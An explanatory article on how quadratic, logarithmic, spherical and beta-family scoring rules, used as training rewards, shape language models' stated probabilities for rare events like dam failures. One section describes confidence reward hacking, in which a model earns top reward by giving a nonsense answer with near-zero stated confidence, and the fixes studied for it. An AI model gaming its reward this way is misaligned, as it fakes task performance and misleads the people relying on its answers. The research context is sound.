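# How the choice of scoring rule used as reward shapes language models' honesty about rare events

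## Rewarding a model for the probabilities it states

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published an early one in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, and AI developers now use such formulas as rewards when they train language models to state probabilities. Suppose an engineer describes a dam to a language model and asks how likely it is to fail this year, and the model answers 0.1%. If the dam has not failed by the end of the year, the scoring rule calculates a number from the 0.1% and that outcome, and a training program uses the number to adjust the model.

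Developers can choose from three standard scoring rules: quadratic, logarithmic and spherical. All three give the highest average reward to a model that reports exactly the probability its information supports. They differ in how much reward a model loses for a wrong report, and the differences are largest for reports close to zero, where the probabilities of dam failures and most other catastrophes lie.

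### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a formula scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this way on several thousand questions about news events. One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The prompt contained the question, the criteria for settling it, and summaries of news articles from before the prediction date. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability between 0 and 1, inside tags so that a program could find it.

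The researchers chose questions that had already resolved, so they could score predictions without waiting, and withheld everything published after the prediction date. The reward depended only on the model's final probability and the outcome, not on its reasoning.

The algorithm then compared the rewards of eight responses to each question, each with its own reasoning and stated probability. The update made a response more likely if its reward was above the average of the eight and less likely if it was below. (The method is a variant of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.) In the dam case, suppose there are only four responses, which put the probability of failure at 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the dam holds, the reward for the 10% response is about 0.007 below the average, and the update pushes the model away from that response. If the dam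 fails, its reward is 0.13 above the average, and the update pushes the model toward it almost eighteen times as strongly.

### The three formulas

Write q for the report, meaning the probability the model states in digits, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. As rewards, where higher is better, the rules are:

- **Quadratic (Brier) rule:** −(q − y)².
- **Logarithmic rule:** ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not.
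- **Spherical rule:** the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²).

In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the logarithmic rule to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the spherical rule to psychology in the 1960s. They credit Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

For the dam, the rewards come out as follows.

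| Report | Quadratic, dam holds | Quadratic, dam fails | Logarithmic, dam holds | Logarithmic, dam fails | Spherical, dam holds | Spherical, dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.000001 | −0.998 | −0.0010 | −6.91 | 0.9999995 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | −0.0001 | −0.980 | −0.0101 | −4.61 | 0.99995 | 0.0101 |
| 10% | −0.01 | −0.810 | −0.105 | −2.30 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

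The levels mean little by themselves. As Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, notes, anyone can multiply a proper rule by a positive constant or add a constant to it and it stays proper, so the spherical rule's positive numbers are no kinder than the quadratic rule's negative ones. The useful comparison runs down a column. When the dam fails, a model that said 0.1% instead of 1% loses a further 0.018 under the quadratic rule, whose rewards run from −1 to 0. Under the spherical rule, which runs from 0 to 1, it loses 0.009. Under the logarithmic rule it loses 2.3, and that column has no bottom: a report of zero followed by a failure earns minus infinity. (In practice trainers usually clip the reports, treating anything below a small floor as if it were at the floor.)

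### Why the truthful report wins

Let p be the warranted probability, the one that the information available to the model supports. A scoring rule is proper if a report of q = p earns the highest expected reward. For the quadratic rule the proof takes one line of algebra. The event happens with probability p, so the expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the model's report does not affect it. The term before it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the truthful report gives the highest expected reward.

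Under a strictly proper rule, the truthful report has a higher expected reward than any other report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the zero-one rule as an example that is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a reward of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. If the evidence warrants a 0.1% probability that a dam will fail, a model that reports 0.1% gets the highest possible expected reward, but so does a model that reports 49%, exaggerating the danger 490-fold.

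The logarithmic and spherical rules are strictly proper too. The slope of the logarithmic rule's expected reward is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The spherical rule's expected reward is the length of the projection of the vector (p, 1 − p) onto the direction of (q, 1 − q). This is greatest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens only when q = p.

It is easy to choose an improper scoring rule by accident. One obvious way to reward a forecaster is to use the probability they gave to whatever happened. In Neyman's example, a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting those beliefs gives an expected reward of 0.54, while reporting that sun is certain gives 0.70. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set the two-outcome version as an exercise, where the penalty is the absolute error and the best report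 is 0 whenever the event's probability is below one half. A model trained on that reward would learn to report a probability of 0 for every rare event.

A response that states no usable probability also needs a penalty. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier experiment with the quadratic rule, describes scoring such a response either −1, the worst possible reward, or −0.25, the reward for reporting 50%. A truthful report has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which never falls below −0.25, so even the milder penalty makes refusing no better than answering truthfully, and in the dam example it makes refusing far worse.

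### Forecasts of events and confidence in answers

The dam question calls for an event forecast, a probability for something that the model's answer does not determine. Much of the research on these rewards instead concerns answer confidence, where the model answers a question, such as a math problem, and reports how likely its answer is to be correct. This changes the incentives, because the model now influences the outcome whose probability it reports.

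When the quadratic rule is the only reward, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right earns an expected −0.24 by giving that answer and truthfully stating 60% confidence. It would earn 0, the maximum, by giving a nonsense answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward permits it.

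Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) close the loophole by adding one point for a correct answer. If the model states its confidence truthfully, its expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving its best answer. They prove that a similar fix exists for any bounded proper rule, but the fix does not work for the logarithmic rule. With the same one-point bonus, an answer that is 50% likely to be right earns an expected −0.19, while nonsense with a stated confidence near zero still earns about 0. A real attempt earns more than nonsense only if it is more than about 65% likely to be right. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but never removes it, because on hard enough questions the expected logarithmic penalty still exceeds the expected bonus.

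None of this counts against using the logarithmic rule for event forecasts, because a model's answer cannot affect whether, for example, a dam fails.

### Honesty and calibration

Gneiting and Raftery describe a strictly proper scoring rule as "encouraging honest quotes by the forecaster". They have in mind a forecaster who holds a belief and then decides what to report. For a language model, belief and report need to be considered separately. A report is honest if it matches what the model "believes", meaning whatever estimate its internal state carries. Reports are calibrated if events given probability q happen in a fraction q of cases.

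A model can be calibrated or honest without being both. If it reports the national average failure rate for every dam in the country, it is well calibrated, but it is not honest if its internal state distinguishes a leaking timber dam from a sound concrete one. If its internal estimate of a sound dam's failure probability is 5% and it reports 5%, it is honest, but the estimate is far too high.

The reward depends only on the stated probability q and the outcome y, not on what the model believes. Training on outcomes therefore affects calibration directly, but it affects honesty only if the model's belief determines the probability it states. Some evidence suggests that this link can be weak. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined the internal states of models from three open-weight families. They found that the direction tracking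 whether a model would answer correctly was nearly perpendicular to the direction tracking its stated confidence. Shifting Mistral-7B's internal state along the confidence direction could raise its average stated confidence on math problems from 65% to 99%, or lower it to 23%. However, these were ordinary base and instruction-tuned models, and training with a scoring rule might bring the two directions closer together.

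Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning for forecasting. It gave short answers to questions about future events, each with a stated confidence. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer would prove right. The probe's expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over bins of the scale) was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. The probe may only have corrected the model's numbers, rather than revealed better estimates inside the model, because it had learned from the outcomes and was no better than the stated confidence at sorting right answers from wrong ones. The comparison does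 show that, after reinforcement learning for forecasting, the model's stated confidence still had calibration errors that could be corrected.

### Why rare events are the hard case

Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, estimate 2,694 failures in about 5.6 million dam-years, or roughly 0.05% per dam per year. They call their rates rough order-of-magnitude figures. Timber dams fail at about 0.39% a year and concrete dams at about 0.035%, so knowing what a dam is made of can change the justified probability elevenfold while leaving it below 0.5%. Answering the engineer's question well depends almost entirely on distinguishing between probabilities in that range.

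Errors in small probabilities have practical consequences. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) describe how the US agency decides where to act among the 360 high- and significant-hazard dams and dikes it is responsible for. Its analysts estimate a yearly probability for each way a dam could fail, generally by eliciting expert judgment, and multiply it by the expected loss of life. If a failure would kill 200 people, lowering its estimated probability from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the expected deaths from 0.2 a year to 0.02.

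Yet outcomes provide very little evidence about which of those reports was better, because they are nearly always "no". If those 360 structures failed independently at the national average rate, a forecaster who reported zero for all of them would have about an 84% chance of going a whole year without a visible mistake. Failures would also be scarce in training data. Turtel and colleagues trained on 7,076 questions, and the event happened in 27% of them, or about 1,900. A set of dam questions of that size would contain three or four failures on average, and about one such set in thirty would contain none, so a model that always reported zero would look almost perfect.

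All strictly proper rules have the same ideal report, but training stops well short of that ideal, so the choice among them may still matter. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can behave differently on finite samples and rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones, but this advice is about experts who respond to incentives and may not carry over to language models. It is an open question whether a model trained with the logarithmic rule would state different probabilities for a dam failure than one trained with the quadratic or spherical rule. It is also unclear whether it would hedge more when the evidence supports a definite number, by drifting toward 50% or the base rate, choosing vague words or declining to answer.

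## What the mathematics says about small probabilities

All three rules give the highest expected reward to the truthful report, so they can differ only in the misreporting loss, which is the expected reward a model loses by reporting a probability q when the evidence warrants p. This loss has an exact formula under each rule, and the three formulas differ when the probabilities are near zero.

### What a wrong report costs

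The quadratic formula is already visible in the algebra that showed the rule to be proper. A report of q earns an expected −(q − p)² − p(1 − p) and the truthful report earns −p(1 − p), so the misreporting loss is

(q − p)².

Only the distance between the two probabilities matters. Saying 41% instead of 50% costs exactly as much as saying 1% instead of 10%.

Under the logarithmic rule, a report of q earns an expected p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting this from the same expression with q = p gives

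p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its first term contains the ratio p/q, so the loss grows without limit as the reported probability q shrinks toward zero while p stays fixed.

The spherical rule needs the geometric picture. A report of q earns the length of the vector (p, 1 − p) times the cosine of the angle θ between that vector and (q, 1 − q). A truthful report makes the angle zero and the cosine one, so the misreporting loss is

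√(p² + (1 − p)²) × (1 − cos θ).

The angle between the vectors for two small probabilities is tiny. For 0.1% and 1%, it is about half a degree, and its cosine is very nearly one.

Suppose the evidence about a dam with a known leak warrants a 1% probability of failure this year, but the model reports 0.1%. The third row of the table shows the loss from that report. For comparison, the first row shows the loss from an error near the middle of the scale, reporting 50% when the evidence warrants 60%.

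| Warranted probability | Report | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0201 | 0.0140 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.0046 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 0.000041 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 | 0.00000041 |

Again, only comparisons within a column mean much. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty for the tenfold understatement about the dam is 0.8% of the penalty for the ten-point error in the middle of the scale. The figure is 0.3% under the spherical rule and 70% under the logarithmic rule.

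The lower rows also show that each time the warranted probability falls by a factor of ten, the loss from reporting a tenth of it falls about a hundredfold under the quadratic and spherical rules, but only about tenfold under the logarithmic rule. When the warranted probability p and the reported probability q are both small, the logarithmic loss, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is close to p(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the ratio q/p. The quadratic loss is close to p²(1 − r)², and the spherical loss is about half of that. The logarithmic loss therefore depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, but it is still proportional to p. For an event with a warranted probability of one in a million, a tenfold understatement loses only about 0.0000014 even under the logarithmic rule.

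Neyman also interprets the misreporting loss as what a forecaster can expect to gain from new information that moves a belief from q to p. Under the logarithmic rule, an inspection report that raises the warranted probability of failure from 0.1% to 1% is therefore worth 70% as much as evidence that moves another forecast from 50% to 60%. Under the quadratic rule, it is worth less than a hundredth as much.

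### The weight function

A single formula covers all of these rules, and it shows where on the scale each one concentrates its penalties. Write S₁(q) for the reward when the event happens and S₀(q) for the reward when it does not. The expected reward is pS₁(q) + (1 − p)S₀(q). If the truthful report is to be best whatever p is, the slope of this expression has to be zero at q = p:

pS₁′(p) + (1 − p)S₀′(p) = 0.

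Rearranging, and writing q for p, gives S₁′(q)/(1 − q) = −S₀′(q)/q. Call the common value w(q), the weight function. The reward then has slope (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and −q·w(q) if it does not, which fits into one line:

slope of the reward in q = w(q)(y − q).

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state this result for losses, so with the sign reversed, and trace it to earlier work by Shuford and colleagues. It holds for every smooth proper rule. It also works in the other direction, because any positive weight function that stays integrable away from the ends of the scale produces a strictly proper rule. Choosing a proper rule therefore comes down to choosing a weight function, and some developers set it directly, as Turtel and colleagues did with two rules from the adjustable beta family. The standard rules have these weights:

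- **Quadratic:** 2.
- **Logarithmic:** 1/(q(1 − q)).
- **Spherical:** 1/(q² + (1 − q)²)^1.5.

The first two are easy to check. The slope of −(q − y)² is 2(y − q), and the slope of ln q is 1/q, which equals (1 − q) times 1/(q(1 − q)). Dividing each weight by its value at 50% removes the arbitrary scale.

| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
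| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 0.35 |

The logarithmic rule puts the most weight on the tails relative to the center of the scale, and the spherical rule puts the least. The spherical weight hardly changes below 1%, so on a set of questions only about rare events, the spherical rule would be nearly indistinguishable from a quadratic rule multiplied by a constant. The two would differ noticeably only if the set also included events near 50%.

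The misreporting loss is the sum of these weights along the stretch of scale between the report and the truth, each multiplied by its distance from the truth:

misreporting loss = ∫ w(c)·|p − c| dc, taken between q and p.

For a small error this is roughly half of w(p) times the squared error.

Reid and Williamson also show that w is the curvature of a truthful forecaster's expected reward, plotted against p. Under a strictly proper rule, this curve is bowl-shaped, high at the ends, where outcomes are predictable, and low in the middle. The misreporting loss, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence, is the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q. The quadratic rule's curve, −p(1 − p), bends equally everywhere. The logarithmic rule's curve, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), bends more and more sharply as p approaches 0 or 1, so even a small misreport there can cause a noticeable loss.

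### One outcome carries the same information under every rule

It is tempting to conclude that the logarithmic rule gets more out of a rare event. The slope formula shows that it does not.

Take one outcome. The slope it produces, w(q)(y − q), is random because y is. On average the slope is w(q)(p − q), which points from the report toward the truth. That is the signal. The standard deviation of the slope is w(q)√(p(1 − p)), and that is the noise. The ratio of signal to noise is

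(p − q)/√(p(1 − p)),

and w has dropped out. A rule that multiplies the signal by 500 multiplies the noise by 500 as well.

At a reported failure probability of 0.1% for the dam, the quadratic rule has a slope of +1.998 if the dam fails and −0.002 if it holds. The logarithmic rule's slopes are some 500 times larger, about +1,000 and −1, but under both rules a failure pushes the report up 999 times as hard as a year without one pushes it down.

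If the evidence warrants 1%, the signal-to-noise ratio from one dam-year is 0.09 under all three rules. For the model that reports 50% when it should report 60%, the ratio is 0.20. The signal grows in proportion to the number of independent outcomes, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The signal therefore reaches twice the noise after about 96 outcomes in the 60% case and about 490 in the dam case. If the model had reported 0.01% when the evidence warranted 0.1%, it would take about 4,900 outcomes.

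The choice of rule still matters because training adjusts one set of model weights using many questions at once, and the rule affects how strongly each question counts relative to the others. If the dam question and the 60% question are in the same batch, the average slope from the dam question is 9% as large as the slope from the other under the quadratic rule, 3% as large under the spherical rule, and more than 22 times as large under the logarithmic rule. These figures measure the slope per unit of probability. Per unit of log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which is arguably more natural when tenfold differences matter, they become 0.04%, 0.01% and 9%. The order of the rules and the signal-to-noise ratio are the same in both units.

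The logarithmic rule arguably divides the influence well. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), and the logarithmic weight is the reciprocal of that variance. Statisticians use the same weighting to combine measurements of unequal precision. Maximizing the logarithmic reward over a data set is also maximum likelihood estimation, which uses large samples efficiently if the model can represent the true probabilities. But if the data include only three or four dam failures, even an efficient estimate of their probability will be imprecise.

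The conclusion has one real exception, a forecaster who can go out and get more evidence. Neyman models this with a coin of unknown bias. Before forecasting, the forecaster may flip it as often as they like at a cost of c per flip, and a proper rule then scores the forecast against one further flip. After n flips, another flip raises the expected score by about p(1 − p)w(p)/(2n²). The forecaster stops when that gain falls below c, which for small c happens after roughly

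√(p(1 − p)w(p)/(2c))

flips. Under the logarithmic rule p(1 − p)w(p) equals one, so the forecaster buys the same number of flips whatever the coin's bias. Under the quadratic rule a forecaster facing a 1% coin stops after about a fifth as many flips as one facing a fair coin, and under the spherical rule after about an eighth. In this setting the rule does affect how much information exists about rare events, because it affects how much effort they receive. A language model that chose how long to reason or how many documents to read would be in a comparable position only if its reward charged for the effort.

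After putting the rules on a common scale and averaging over coins of every bias, Neyman finds that the best rule depends on how one measures the final error. For average absolute or squared error, a rule harsher near zero than the logarithmic rule comes close to the best possible. The logarithmic rule comes close for the fourth power of the error, the quadratic rule for the sixteenth, and the spherical rule for the 128th. High powers give almost all the weight to the largest absolute errors, which arise mostly at probabilities near the middle of the scale, so the results for those powers are of little use for judging forecasts of rare events such as dam failures.

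### When a report of zero beats a report of 2.5%

Trained models seldom report the right probability, so it matters in practice how a scoring rule ranks two wrong reports. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the quadratic rule ranks them wrongly when events are rare. In his example, an event has a probability of 1/10, and one forecaster always says zero while another always says 1/4. Their squared errors relative to the truth are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecaster who says zero scores better. Jewson calls the zero forecast "a disaster", because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and regards 1/4 as a tolerable guess. He finds it even more striking that zero beats 1/400 when the probability is 1/1000.

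Under the quadratic rule, a report of zero has a better expected score than any report more than twice the warranted probability. If the evidence about the dam warrants 1%, reporting zero loses 0.0001 in expectation and reporting 2.5% loses 0.000225. The spherical rule has the same property, with a threshold just under 2% in this example. Jewson argues that people intuitively compare small probabilities by their ratio, whereas the quadratic rule compares them by their difference. He worries that forecasters who calibrate with the quadratic score will drift toward very small or zero probabilities. He recommends using the likelihood instead, which is the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened. Its logarithm is the total logarithmic reward.

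His case for the replacement contains a slip that matters a great deal for rare events. He writes that the second forecast has the higher likelihood in all samples, but this is true only of samples where the event happens at least once. If it never happens, the zero forecast has a likelihood of one, higher than any other forecast. With a probability of 1/1000, about 37% of samples of a thousand trials contain no event. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of zero has the worst possible expected score, but on a training set without failures it gets the best score, as it does under the quadratic rule.

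The quadratic rule can be defended, because it still ranks the truth above both wrong forecasts, and which of those is worse depends on how the forecast is used. When the truth is 1%, an operator who evacuates the valley at any probability above 2% is better served by a forecast of zero than by one of 2.5%, while an operator whose threshold is 0.5% is better served by 2.5%. Jewson accepts part of this. He restricts his argument to users who cannot say in advance what decisions they will face, and says that others may be able to judge forecasts by the quality of their decisions. His intuition is sound for a catastrophe that warrants action at low probabilities, but that is because a forecast of zero is the more harmful error in such a case, not because squared error is defective in general.

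### Too much sensitivity near zero

The economist Reinhard Selten made the opposite complaint in 1998, that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, cite his point that very small probabilities are hard to assign and that a forecaster may choose them arbitrarily just to avoid an infinite loss.

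Suppose one model gives the leaking dam a one-in-a-million chance of failing and another gives it one in a billion, when the evidence warrants 1%. To an engineer, these are essentially the same mistake. If the dam fails, the logarithmic rule gives the models −13.8 and −20.7. The expected difference between their rewards is 0.069, more than three times the expected loss from saying 50% when the evidence warrants 60%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected difference is about 0.00000002. If a model reports exactly zero and the dam fails, the logarithmic rule makes its average reward minus infinity, however good its other forecasts were, unless the trainer clips the reports.

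Buchweitz and colleagues cite Benedetti as defending the scoring rule's infinite penalty because it makes forecasters assess every possible event carefully, however unlikely. Machete (2012) also defends the rule, arguing in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that forecasters should not assign zero probability to possible events, and points to Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of an event as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k occurrences in n trials, assuming that every underlying rate was equally plausible at the start. After a thousand dam-years without a failure, it gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The estimate shrinks with each further year without a failure but never reaches zero.

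The weight function also provides a more technical defense of the logarithmic rule, because it limits the misreporting loss under many other rules. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) shows that if a smooth proper loss is also convex in the report, its weight at any q below 50% is at most w(½)/(2q), with a mirror-image limit above 50%. The logarithmic weight is always larger than 1/q. Adding up the weights between report and truth shows that the misreporting loss under any such rule is at most w(½)/2 times the logarithmic misreporting loss. For the quadratic rule, that factor is 1. The spherical loss is not convex in q, but its weight never exceeds 2.83 and the logarithmic weight never falls below 4, so its misreporting loss is at most 0.71 times the logarithmic one.

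A small logarithmic misreporting loss therefore guarantees a small loss under the other two rules, but a small loss under those rules does not guarantee a small logarithmic loss. For example, reporting a probability of zero for the leaking dam gives a quadratic loss of 0.0001 and an infinite logarithmic loss. This is a good reason for developers to choose the logarithmic rule when they don't know how people will use a model's forecasts.

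It does not fully answer Selten, though. The bound applies if training makes the logarithmic loss small, and his worry is about what a forecaster has to do to make it small. How serious that worry is seems to depend on the evidence. Failure records can show that timber dams and concrete dams fail at different rates, and sensitivity to that difference is useful. No comparable record can show whether a particular dam's chance of failure is one in a million or one in a billion, so a reward that depends on that distinction mostly rewards guesswork.

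### Which way to err

The weight function also determines whether a rule penalizes overstating a rare event more or less than understating it. Machete compares two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions. The logarithmic rule gives a better expected score to the forecast nearer 50%, which for a rare event is the overstatement. The spherical rule favors the other forecast, and the quadratic rule gives both the same expected score.

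Machete proves this separately for each rule, but the weights show why it holds. The logarithmic weight rises toward zero, so an understatement of a small probability spans a more heavily weighted part of the scale than an overstatement of the same size. The spherical weight falls slightly toward zero, which reverses the comparison. The quadratic weight is constant. The table gives the losses when the evidence warrants a probability of 1%.

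| Report | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 0.000041 |
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0019 | 0.0000128 |
| 1.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0010 | 0.0000130 |
| 2% | 0.000100 | 0.0031 | 0.000053 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 | 0.0050 |

When the true probability is 1%, the logarithmic rule penalizes understating it by half a percentage point about twice as much as overstating it by the same amount. A model that reports 1.75% loses about as much as one that reports 0.5%. The spherical rule penalizes overstating more for half-point errors, but only by 2%, which is too little to matter much for probabilities this small.

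Based on this result, Machete recommends the logarithmic rule for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies that underestimate the risk may be lax about water use and run short. He recommends the spherical rule for forecasts of extreme inflation, because an exaggerated probability could set off panic buying. He denies that choosing rules this way encourages dishonesty. Forecasters can report their best judgment and still be wrong, and whoever picks the rule decides which wrong judgments score better.

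The advice rests on measuring errors in percentage points, which is a questionable choice for small probabilities. If errors are compared by factor instead, understating is penalized less than overstating. When the true probability is 1%, reporting 2% has an expected loss of 0.0031 under the logarithmic rule, while reporting 0.5% has an expected loss of 0.0019. Buchweitz and colleagues prove a general version for Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare independent events. They show that logarithmic loss is greater for overstating the rate by a given factor than for understating it by the same factor, and remark that Machete reached different conclusions in a different setting. For a single rare event the two results are compatible, since doubling a small probability moves it twice as many percentage points as halving it.

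When errors are measured as factors, all three rules penalize understatement less than overstatement, and the logarithmic rule has the smallest imbalance. If the true probability is 1%, the logarithmic rule penalizes a report of 10% about 5 times as heavily as a report of 0.1%. The ratio is 100 under the quadratic rule and about 120 under the spherical rule. This measure suits a model whose sampled reports for one dam are scattered over 0.1%, 1% and 10%, because its errors are factors of ten. For such a model, the common description of the logarithmic rule as the one that favors caution is true only in comparison with the other two.

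Buchweitz and colleagues extend the argument by asking whether a forecaster who expects to be wrong should deliberately adjust the forecast. In their setup, the forecaster knows the distribution of past data perfectly but suspects that the future will differ from it, by a factor that is as likely to raise a parameter as to lower it. They show that deviating from the past distribution generally improves the expected score, and they call this hedging. The direction of the deviation depends on the scoring rule and the family of distributions.

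For a single yes-or-no event whose rate is uncertain, the expected reward depends only on the average of the possible rates. Suppose dams of a certain type have failed at 1% a year, and next year's rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.5%. The average is 1.25%, so every strictly proper rule makes 1.25% the best report. If the rate is instead equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than 1%, the best report is 5.05%. These higher figures are the warranted probabilities once the model takes its doubt about the rate into account, so reporting them doesn't go beyond the evidence.

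## When missing a catastrophe costs more than a false alarm

The three scoring rules depend only on the report and the outcome, but anyone deciding what to do about a dam also needs to know how much harm a failure would do to the people below it. Suppose the operator can lower the reservoir for a year at a cost of $1 million, preventing a failure that would cause $200 million of damage. Leaving the reservoir full costs, on average, $200 million times the probability of failure, so lowering it is cheaper whenever that probability is above 1/200, or 0.5%. In general, the threshold probability for acting is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

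An error in the forecast matters to this operator only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. If the evidence warrants 1%, reports of 0.6% and 30% both lead to the right decision, while a report of 0.4% leads to the wrong one.

### Every proper rule is a mixture of decisions

Count the preventable loss as 1, so that a precaution costing c is worth taking at any probability above c. A false alarm then wastes c, and a missed failure costs 1 − c more than acting would have. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a way of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-option decisions as special cases. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, spell out the connection. Up to a constant, the penalties under any proper rule are

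if the dam fails: ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc, taken from q to 1;

if the dam holds: ∫ c·w(c) dc, taken from 0 to q.

If the dam fails, a report of q has misled every operator whose threshold is above q, and the first integral adds up their losses. If the dam holds, the report has misled the operators with thresholds below q, and the second integral adds up theirs. The weight function w sets how much each threshold counts. With w = 2, the integrals equal (1 − q)² and q², the quadratic rule's penalties.

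The quadratic rule suits a forecaster whose users' precautions are equally likely to cost any fraction of the loss they guard against, from nothing to all of it. Levinstein (2017) concludes in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions that person expects to face. For a language model, the decisions that matter are those of the people who will read its forecasts.

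Precautions against catastrophes often cost far less than 1% of the loss, so the probability threshold for taking them is often far below 1%. The quadratic rule puts 1% of its total weight on thresholds below 1%, and the spherical rule puts about 0.5% there. The logarithmic rule's total weight is infinite, so its share below 1% depends on where probabilities are clipped. The share is about 17% with a floor of 0.1% and 25% with a floor of 0.01%. But the clipped rule gives no weight to decisions with thresholds below the floor.

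### What the beta family emphasizes

Developers who know roughly which thresholds matter can choose the weights to match. Buja and colleagues proposed the beta family for this purpose, with weights

w(q) = q^(α−1) · (1 − q)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives the quadratic rule, up to a constant, and α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic rule. When α is smaller than β, the rule puts more weight on low probabilities. Buja and colleagues suggest choosing α and β so that either the mean of the weights, α/(α + β), or their peak, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), equals the threshold of interest.

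Turtel and colleagues trained one of their models with Beta(2,8), which they describe as placing greater weight on errors in lower-probability regions. It does so for probabilities around 10% or 20%, but not for the much smaller probabilities typical of catastrophes. The weighting has a mean of 20%, peaks at 12.5%, and falls to zero at a probability of zero. With both totals set to 1, it exceeds the quadratic rule's weighting only between about 1.6% and 38%. Thresholds below 1% get about 0.3% of the total weight, a third of what they get under the quadratic rule. We can therefore learn little from the behavior of a model trained with Beta(2,8) about how a reward designed for rare disasters would work.

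Near a threshold of zero, the weight shrinks to nothing if the parameter α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. Merkle and Steyvers examined a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45 in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*. Its mean is about 10%, fairly close to that of Beta(2,8), but it puts 28% of its weight on thresholds below 1%. Its penalties are also bounded, so it needs no clipping.

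This rule changed the ranking of human forecasters considerably. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 people who had forecast world events with the crowd's average forecast. The average beat 519 of them under the quadratic rule, but only 333 under the low-probability rule. They explain that the average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but was penalized heavily when something did. A weakness of the low-probability rule is that it gives nearly the same score to all reports from about 70% to 100%, so a model trained with it would have little reason to distinguish a likely event from a near-certain one.

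Some users may want a rule that penalizes understating a risk by a given factor more than overstating it by the same factor. None of the three standard rules does this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the weight 1/(q + ε)^k, where the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite for a report of zero. It shows that understatement is penalized more only if k is above 1.5. Even the logarithmic rule penalizes understatement too little for these users, because near zero it behaves like k = 1.

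Parulekar and Liu used their rule to compare methods of estimating how often small language models would produce particular outputs whose true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat its strongest competitor in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily, the competitor could score better because it tended to overestimate.

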